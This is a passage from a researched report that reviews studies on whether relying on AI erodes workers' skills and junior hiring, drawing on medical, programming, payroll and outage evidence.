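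Together, these studies are consistent with doctors' skill declining while they use a tool and recovering soon after they stop. That pattern would favour reversible diffusion, but none of the studies followed the same doctors through both the decline and the recovery.

### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 software engineers, most junior, and asked them to complete two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

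The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". It is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The gap was largest on debugging (finding errors in code and working out their cause). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

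Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| What people did | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
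| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as those without AI and took no longer. They ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how people learn to debug. Those who had AI fix their errors scored lowest and took the longest.

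These groups are very small, and participants chose their own methods. Better programmers may prefer to ask about concepts, and if so, telling everyone to do that would help less than the table suggests. Only the overall gap is supported by random assignment. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the low scorers would have caught up on their next project.

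In interviews for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), some developers said that AI helped them pick up technologies faster but left them with a superficial understanding.

### Code that its owner can't recognise

A coding agent can write a whole program, whereas an assistant in a side window leaves some of the writing to the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves.

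Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than those who used the chatbot. All the students then answered questions about their own programs. Averaged across the four types of question, those who used the agent got about 67% right and those who used the chatbot about 84%, a large effect (d above 0.80).

| Question about the student's own program | Agent | Chatbot |
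|---|---|---|
| Which names and labels does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent pieces of code is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent's users barely recognised their own programs, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing when they chose between two pieces of code. But they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change. They may have understood how the game behaved without knowing how the code produced that behaviour, although Balepur and colleagues suspect the prediction questions were too easy.

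Students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, using only the restricted chatbot. The agent's users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues split the estimate into parts:

+17.7 (better starting program) − 20.4 (weaker comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = +3.8 points

On this analysis, the agent gave its users a better program but left them less able to extend it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The estimates of these separate effects are less reliable than the estimate of the overall effect, because the experiment randomly assigned the tool but not how well people understood their code. The interval is also wide enough that the agent's users could have kept a sizeable lead or fallen well behind.

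Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But there were only seven file-by-file reviewers, and they knew more about web programming beforehand. Students who wrote technical instructions scored 74%, against 65% for those who pasted in the task description, and these two groups had similar backgrounds. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average, so people seem to learn more about code by writing it than by reviewing it.

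The chatbot users also had AI, so the experiment doesn't show that AI in general damages comprehension. The result fits Battu's model, in which people keep an ability when AI helps them explore but lose it when AI explores for them. Employers may find this hard to apply, because the students preferred the agent even though they recognised that they understood less.

It is hard to know whether such effects add up across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but not at the scale of real use. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in the field towards patterns of practice consistent with AI help. The shift came from newer cohorts rather than from established users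 changing their habits, but the data could not establish that AI had caused it.

### What a supervisor needs to know

Part of what these people failed to learn would matter only if AI went away. People don't need to remember the exact spelling of a command while an assistant can supply it, and Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a web search can correct such mistakes. The weakness in debugging is more serious because someone who can't find the cause of an error has trouble checking AI's code today, even if AI remains available.

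Balepur and colleagues' results are mixed. Failing to recognise one of two equivalent pieces of code does little harm, since both do the same thing. But a reviewer who doesn't know what a piece of code is for will have trouble judging whether it belongs there. The agent's users could still predict the effects of a change, which is useful for supervision.

For colonoscopy, the effect of losing skills depends on what the detection software misses. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall out of view or withdrawn the camera too quickly. They also worry that the software seems to help less with serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. If a doctor searches less thoroughly because she expects the software to mark any polyp, the patient can be harmed even while the software is in use.

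If checking has been neglected, lost skills could therefore make that harder to correct. Giving reviewers more time and authority won't help much if they no longer know what an error looks like. The two programming experiments didn't test this directly, because they didn't ask participants to approve or reject faulty AI work.

### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

The evidence about institutional knowledge is less direct than the evidence from these experiments. Ford lost undocumented knowledge of recurring faults when engineers left, which shows that such a loss can be expensive. The case doesn't show how much AI contributed to the loss, because experienced people also retire from companies that use no AI.

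AI may change how knowledge moves between the people who remain. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software engineers reported that when they worked with AI, they less often broke large problems into smaller parts or used a debugger, a tool for stepping through code line by line. The study attributes part of the change in their work to asking AI for information instead of reading documentation. If engineers stop reading a company's documents, they may not notice when those documents are out of date. The survey covers engineers' perceptions of their own work and does not measure institutional knowledge.

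Delegation can also lead people to write more down. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no training in software engineering who used AI agents to build and run a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. Each session started fresh, so she kept a rulebook that the agent reread every time. When something went wrong, the agent fixed it, looked for similar faults and proposed a lesson for the rulebook, which she approved or rejected. Many human teams never keep such a record, which would still be available if she left.

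Her checks had covered 69 of 84 items from outside security standards before anyone consulted those standards. However, several checks failed without her noticing at first. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned results, so missing checks didn't lower it. In the worst case, a monitor misclassified long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice.

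The rulebook could preserve lessons only from failures that somebody had noticed. She learned to be suspicious of passing tests. She told the researchers "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and she recreated faults to see whether her tests caught them. That is good supervision by someone who can't read the code, but a successor with the same background would inherit the rules without being able to judge whether the code followed them. In a business like this one, nobody may ever have known the software in detail, in which case the owner could not recover that knowledge by rehiring a former employee.

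This evidence comes from one operator on one platform, and she helped create the process the study describes. Measuring the loss of institutional knowledge would require comparing teams in the same organisation. Researchers could record how long each team takes to solve an unusual problem before and after an experienced member leaves, and whether teams that delegate heavily slow down more. They would also have to check what the teams had written down, because good records could make up for a departure whether or not a team delegates heavily.

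### AI as a means of spreading expertise

AI can also give inexperienced people access to knowledge that used to take years to acquire. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others in which call-centre workers resolved 15% more problems on average with an AI assistant. Less experienced and less skilled workers tended to gain the most, in that study and in others on consulting, legal work and writing. A firm whose best agents are about to retire would find such an assistant valuable, especially if it passes on what those agents know.

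However, people can do better work with AI without learning to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin also describe an experiment in which people wrote better posts and performance reviews with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. In another study, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away, and the researchers compared the tool to an "exoskeleton". AI also does not always help the people who need it most. When small business owners in Kenya got advice from an AI model, those who were already doing well improved their results, while those who were struggling did worse.

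Evidence about lasting skills is more relevant. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI detection software than in those of doctors who had trained conventionally. This would fit with the software teaching trainees what to look for. However, the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have produced the result. The Norwegian trial, which was larger, found that less experienced doctors improved with the software but showed no clear gain after it was removed.

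So the evidence that AI helps less experienced workers perform better is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more skilled. The difference is crucial to whether an employer can take work back from AI. If a call centre replaces departing experts with beginners who do equally good work with an AI assistant, its customers may notice no change, but the centre becomes more dependent on the assistant unless the beginners learn to do the work without it.

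### How long recovery would take

To test whether skills recover as slowly or incompletely as the ratchet account predicts, researchers need to measure people's unaided ability before they start using AI, when they stop, and as they practise without it.

| Study | Exposure to AI | Test of unaided ability | Did it measure recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Up to three months | While doctors still used AI in other examinations | No |
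| Pedersen and colleagues | A run of about 100 or more examinations for most doctors | Over the months after removal | Only as an average, with no measure of the earlier loss |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | No |
| Balepur and colleagues | Up to 50 minutes | Straight afterwards, with a restricted chatbot for the second task | No |

None of these studies gives a recovery time, so they can't support either the very slow relearning in Park and colleagues' model or the fast early relearning in Lambiotte's. The exposures are also brief compared with the years of delegation that matter for a ratchet.

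In a short follow-up, researchers could bring back Shen and Tamkin's participants, give them more tasks without AI, and record how many hours the low scorers need to match the others. If they catch up in an afternoon, an employer can repair the loss cheaply whenever it chooses. If the gap persists for weeks, the employer has to pay for a long period of poor work and needs people experienced enough to teach.

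## What employment data show about displacement and the training of newcomers

If employers stop hiring beginners because of AI, there may eventually be too few experienced people to take work back from AI or teach others to do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to displace workers and some employers to stop developing people before AI can replace them (anticipatory disinvestment). Payroll records can show whether jobs are disappearing, but they are less useful for testing anticipatory disinvestment because they don't show why a firm turned applicants away.

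By mid-2026 there was no clear sign of displacement across whole economies. Researchers disagree mainly about young people in office jobs, whose prospects have worsened in several countries.

### Scoring jobs by what AI could do

Payroll records don't show whether AI took over part of somebody's job. Most researchers therefore use exposure studies, which estimate how much of the work in each occupation AI could do, then compare employment in occupations with high and low scores.

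Researchers start with a list of an occupation's tasks. A bookkeeper's list might include recording payments, chasing late ones and explaining the accounts to the owner. People or an AI model rate how far a language model could do or speed up each task, and the researchers combine the ratings into an exposure score for the occupation. They rank occupations by score, divide them into groups, often five equal ones called quintiles, and follow employment in each group, starting before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

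An exposure score measures AI's potential to affect an occupation, so an occupation can score high even if nobody in it uses AI. Software developers and technical writers score high, while electricians and janitors score low. People in high-scoring occupations are also more likely to have degrees and to be able to work from home, so anything else that affected such people after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

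### The gap among young workers

The best-known exposure study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

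Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares the two groups:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 11%, which left it 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

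The headline figure also now measures something different. Earlier versions reported a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, after adjusting for events that affected a whole firm. The 2026 version emphasises the comparison without this adjustment, which already showed a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the like-for-like increase is from 15% to 19%. The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations, and the firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to such choices. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which summarises the update, accepts that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

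The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so few of them seem to have lost a job to AI.

Freelancers can lose work without anyone laying them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. This is more direct evidence of displacement than the payroll data, but the effect was small and limited to one kind of work.

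### What the controls change

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of the most and least exposed quintiles, this time adjusting for other differences between occupations and using firms they could follow from 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
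| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. If the pandemic left new graduates worse prepared, the smaller estimate may be closer to AI's effect. But if AI threatens graduates' jobs because it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect.

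The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below where it started. The end of a temporary boom therefore can't explain the whole fall.

The gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The survey's gap is not distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights. ADP's records also include few very small firms, where some of the missing young workers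 may have found jobs.

Administrative records outside ADP do show a decline in young workers' employment. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Lee Tucker, compares industries in each state by their exposure to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

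### Remote work and interest rates

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the decline in junior hiring to remote work. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have a reason to prefer experienced people.

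The occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler considered either factor alone, it predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires between occupations one standard deviation below and above the average. When they considered both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations.

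Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could with ADP's records and still found that AI exposure predicted a falling junior share. They suspect the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and define juniors by their role and work history, while the replication uses payrolls and defines them by age. When two explanations overlap this much, such differences can determine which one appears to explain the decline.

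Both explanations may be partly right. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate tasks that machines could read. Lambert and Schindler find their explanation hopeful because managers can learn to train people remotely. If they are right, the supply of experienced workers may still shrink, but delegation to AI would not be the main cause, so the decline would not be evidence of a ratchet.

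Timing is a problem for any explanation based on AI alone. Deming points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The fall in Tucker's data came immediately after the release, but Employ America notes that few American firms were using AI even in September 2023. According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since acknowledged that AI's effects may not have begun until 2024.

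American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which fits the early timing better. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher rates for the results of the first Stanford study. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mostly through goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. The stronger objection to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

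### Why unemployment looks different

Some studies find little displacement because they measure unemployment instead of employment in particular occupations. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. That result is compatible with falling employment in some occupations. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café, the number of young programmers falls but unemployment doesn't rise.

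*Graduating Into Disruption* (2026) deals with this by scoring the exposure of college majors instead of occupations, so a computer science graduate who works in a café is still in the exposed group.

Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, therefore argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak market for young graduates. The wider rise in unemployment is good evidence that AI is not the whole explanation, but a general slowdown could still hide a smaller effect in exposed jobs.

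The junior share of new hires can also mislead because it falls when firms hire more people with experience and just as many beginners. In this case, entry-level hires fell too, by between 14% and 29% depending on the country, according to Fortune's (2026) report of Lambert and Schindler's results.

### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't should show whether the adopters are the ones hiring fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) made this comparison in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

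Two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish workers who used chatbots had neither gained nor lost pay or hours on average, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too. But hiring of young workers and total wage bills had changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet displaced many workers at the places that used them. But the employment records stop in December 2024, before agents were common in offices. The comparison would also miss a decline that affected adopters and non-adopters equally. The Danish result therefore can't rule out anticipatory disinvestment, in which an employer that has bought no AI may stop taking trainees because it expects to buy some soon.

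Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached a different conclusion in a 2025 study of the United States. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, the study used job advertisements to identify firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI, and found that junior employment had declined at those firms, mainly because hiring slowed. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture who actually uses a general tool such as a chatbot. But the two studies could both be correct about different kinds of adoption, since a firm that recruits AI integrators may be reorganising its work, while one that encourages chatbot use may be changing very little.

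NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a third comparison, a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. As with the surveys of small businesses, these firms may have been growing before they adopted AI, but the result shows that firms can spend heavily on AI and still hire beginners.

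### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes monthly counts of the job cuts American employers announce, grouped by the reasons employers give, including AI. Employers may cite AI for cuts they made for other reasons, or call AI-related cuts "restructuring" to avoid criticism. Announced cuts may also never happen, as at Commonwealth Bank.

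Official records are a better test, although they rarely include the reason for a layoff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. In their own data, the rate at which people left jobs fell after 2022 across age groups and exposure levels. That would be hard to reconcile with a wave of AI layoffs large enough to affect the whole labour market.

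### Whether employers are giving up on training early

Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring helps to separate anticipatory disinvestment from other reasons for taking fewer beginners. In slightly simplified notation, a trainee's value to a firm is:

V = (y − w + λS) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

Here y is what the trainee adds to output each year, minus the value of the time experienced staff spend supervising her, and w is her wage. λ is the yearly rate at which trainees become experienced, and S is what an experienced worker is worth to the firm beyond her pay. r is the firm's cost of capital, and δ is the rate at which trainees leave.

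Suppose a trainee claims handler costs the insurer $10,000 a year more than she contributes. Training takes four years on average, so λ is 0.25, and an experienced handler is worth $100,000. With a 10% cost of capital and 15% of trainees leaving each year, the trainee is worth $30,000. Events of different kinds would roughly halve that figure.

| What changes (invented figures) | Trainee's value |
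|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 |
| AI does some of her work, and her yearly net cost rises to $17,500 | $15,000 |
| A downturn leaves her less to do, with the same net cost | $15,000 |
| Remote work stretches her training to six years | $16,000 |
| The insurer expects AI to reduce an experienced handler's value to $70,000 | $15,000 |

In the model, hiring is proportional to this value, so the insurer would take on about half as many trainees in each case. Only the last case is anticipatory disinvestment, and a researcher could not tell it from the others using payroll records.

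Managers' expectations offer a more direct clue. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in 2026, with large firms overrepresented. Among those with any need for entry-level staff, 31.3% expected AI to reduce their hiring of such staff over the next two years and 5.5% expected an increase. For experienced staff, the figures were 24.9% and 10.1%. For both groups, most expected no effect.

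These managers' answers are forecasts, and respondents to McKinsey's surveys have overestimated how soon AI would reduce their workforces. A mistaken forecast can still do damage if a firm stops training people because of it. But the managers weren't asked whether AI could already do the work, so some may have been planning an ordinary adjustment to tools that already worked.

An experiment in the same survey suggests that managers do take AI's abilities into account. Rost and Stephany asked half the managers, chosen at random, to imagine needing more capacity for standardised entry-level tasks such as maintaining data. The others imagined needing it for entry-level tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was about half a point lower in the second group. This looks more like replacing particular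 tasks than giving up on beginners altogether. However, beginners have traditionally learned from standardised tasks, so firms could unintentionally weaken beginners' training by automating them.

The ADP data also fit somewhat better with employers already substituting AI for young workers than with employers acting on expectations about future AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to complete tasks for them, with no similar pattern where people mainly used it to help with their work. If employers were acting mostly on expectations, the decline should depend less on how people use today's tools.

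Employers still wanted experienced staff, which also counts against the idea that they expected AI to replace everyone soon. But if the insurer expects AI to take over in five years, an experienced handler hired today is useful for all five, while a trainee who needs four years to learn the job is useful for only one. Employers who expect AI to take over could therefore cut junior hiring long before senior hiring. None of these studies measures spending on training, and together they neither prove nor rule out that employers are investing less in newcomers because they expect AI to do the work.

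### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of national income is the published statistic closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because it measures how much of an economy's income goes to people for their work. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) claims that generative AI is reinforcing a long-standing shift of income from labour to capital. Because that shift began before generative AI, its continuation does not by itself show that AI contributed.

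Any contribution from missing entry-level jobs would also be small so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. The difference between an 11% fall and 10% growth in that group is at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). If the sample were typical of the country and labour received 60% of GDP, the missing pay would be about 0.7% of GDP. The true figure would be lower, because beginners earn less than average, many found other work, and AI may not have caused the whole gap.

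Changes of that size are hard to attribute to one cause, since labour's share also moves as profits rise and fall with the business cycle. High profits at companies that sell AI chips could lower labour's share even if their customers had not replaced any workers.

Researchers would need to compare labour's share at firms that adopted AI with its share at similar firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard did part of this by showing that wage bills had not changed at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. But their data on firms' finances ended in 2022, so they couldn't tell whether those firms were producing more for the same wages, which would have reduced labour's share. So there is no good basis yet for attributing a change in labour's national share to AI.

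### A ratchet or a downturn

In a downturn, employers hire fewer beginners because they have less work, and they hire again when demand returns. EPI's *Class of 2026* series attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low hiring rate. If that is the main cause, junior hiring should recover both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that are not. If AI has replaced beginners' work or employers have stopped training them, hiring should stay low in exposed occupations even as it recovers elsewhere.

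The signs in 2026 were mixed. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers expected in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more. These figures reflect plans rather than actual hiring, and they cover all kinds of jobs. The gap in the ADP data, however, was still widening in June.

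A lasting fall in employment in exposed occupations would be evidence of a ratchet only if employers later wanted experienced people and couldn't find them. Such a shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced workers, of whom 50 retire each year and 50 former trainees replace them. If employers take 19% fewer trainees for four years, the profession will eventually be 38 people short, or about 4%. It could cover that by persuading a few people to retire later. If the lower intake lasts 20 years, the profession will eventually be 190 short. If training takes five years, cuts made in 2023 would not reduce the number of newly experienced workers until 2028, so the absence of a shortage in 2026 is almost no evidence against a ratchet.

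Pay may give an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed jobs than in others, which could mean employers were competing for experience. But pay for people who stayed in exposed jobs rose more slowly, which suggests the opposite. Rising pay for both groups would be better evidence of such competition, especially in the occupations that had cut junior hiring most.

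In Lambert and Schindler's model, each trainee takes up part of a senior colleague's time, so the number of experienced staff employers have left limits how fast they could end a shortage by training newcomers. A firm with too few senior people would have to choose between getting its work done and teaching beginners, and it could easily avoid that choice by delegating more of the work to AI.

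## What happens when the tools are withdrawn

An employer could take AI away from its staff to find out whether they can still do the work they delegate to it. Few employers have tried this, but staff have sometimes lost access because of governments, suppliers or technical faults. People who lose a tool may do the work themselves, switch to another AI system, or wait for the tool to come back. Only the first response shows whether they can still do the work. People who switch don't depend on one supplier, but they may depend on AI as much as before.

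### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over privacy concerns. Because the block was sudden and applied to only one country, researchers could use public GitHub records to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a first analysis published within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, covered just over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days there was no detectable difference.

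Kreitmeir and Raschky thought people had spent those two days finding ways around the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day and fell back over the next three. Use of a hard-to-block route into Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% that week.

The 50% figure is imprecise because releases are rare. Users published one on only about 2.4% of days, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The data are therefore consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, nor did releases by people who listed no organisation.

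Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of users' output, but Italян users did become less likely to close issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes.

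Less experienced Italians (those with newer accounts) became about 10% more likely to do some productive work on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving these users wrong answers that took time to find and fix, but say it may only have distracted them.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result by studying the whole four-week block. It compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output of new projects, commits and pull requests by 6.4%, and their use of programming languages that were new to them by 8.4%. The less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what the other study found.

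Bonabi and colleagues argue that a four-day window is too short, because programmers work in longer cycles of design, testing and feedback. But a four-week average does not show how quickly anyone recovered. Over 20 working days, output would average 6.4% below normal whether it fell by 64% for two days and then recovered, or stayed 6.4% down throughout.

The 2024 results make a large early fall unlikely, because their margin of error allows for a drop of at most about 4% in the chance that an Italian user was active on a given day. If both studies are right, the loss must have grown after the first week, the opposite of a quick recovery. The studies also used different measures and comparison countries, so their results may simply conflict. Either way, the claim that Italian programmers recovered within days depends mainly on a paper that its own authors replaced.

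Italy's ChatGPT block is also a weak test of whether people can work without AI. Many programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, and others used a VPN to reach ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so nobody had relied on it for long, and most experienced programmers had learned their trade without it. Both gradual disempowerment and ordinary diffusion would predict that people could cope.

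### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. By the time of the study, some people had used AI for most of their working lives. Six of the participants were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use AI, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

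The participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some worked overtime, and some accepted lower quality. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing her English in emails to her professor. Others dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended. A few asked other people for help and found it better than AI's. But asking felt like an imposition, and one participant worried about being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could look up.

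All ten participants said that AI had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties more cautiously, as a sign that people had arranged their work around AI rather than as proof that their skills had declined. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because it did not measure output or test anyone's ability. Ten volunteers are also too few to represent office workers.

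One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. Any voluntary study of withdrawal has this problem, since the people who depend most on AI have the most reason not to take part.

Short interruptions are hard to interpret because people can postpone their work. Suppose the wholesaler's agent fails on a Tuesday and its clerk leaves the day's invoices until Wednesday, when the agent is back. The firm's records will be the same whether or not she could have matched them herself.

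Skills also don't fade or return within a day. How well the clerk copes on Tuesday depends on how much she practised in the months before, and she has no time to relearn anything before the agent comes back. A short outage therefore gives a rough measure of disruption but almost no information about recovery.

Outages can also interrupt more than AI. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which many websites rely on to deliver their pages, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Oh and colleagues mention news reports of how much workers missed ChatGPT. Even a careful count of the work lost that day would have mixed the effects of losing AI and losing other services.

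### Changing supplier

OpenAI's plan to withdraw its models from Cursor in late 2026 might have provided better evidence, but the withdrawal never happened. Cursor is a program for writing code with AI, and its users can choose between models from several companies. After Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days after the announcement.

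On the day access was due to end, OpenAI extended it without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models would stay in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and that more developers would get access to its Astra models.

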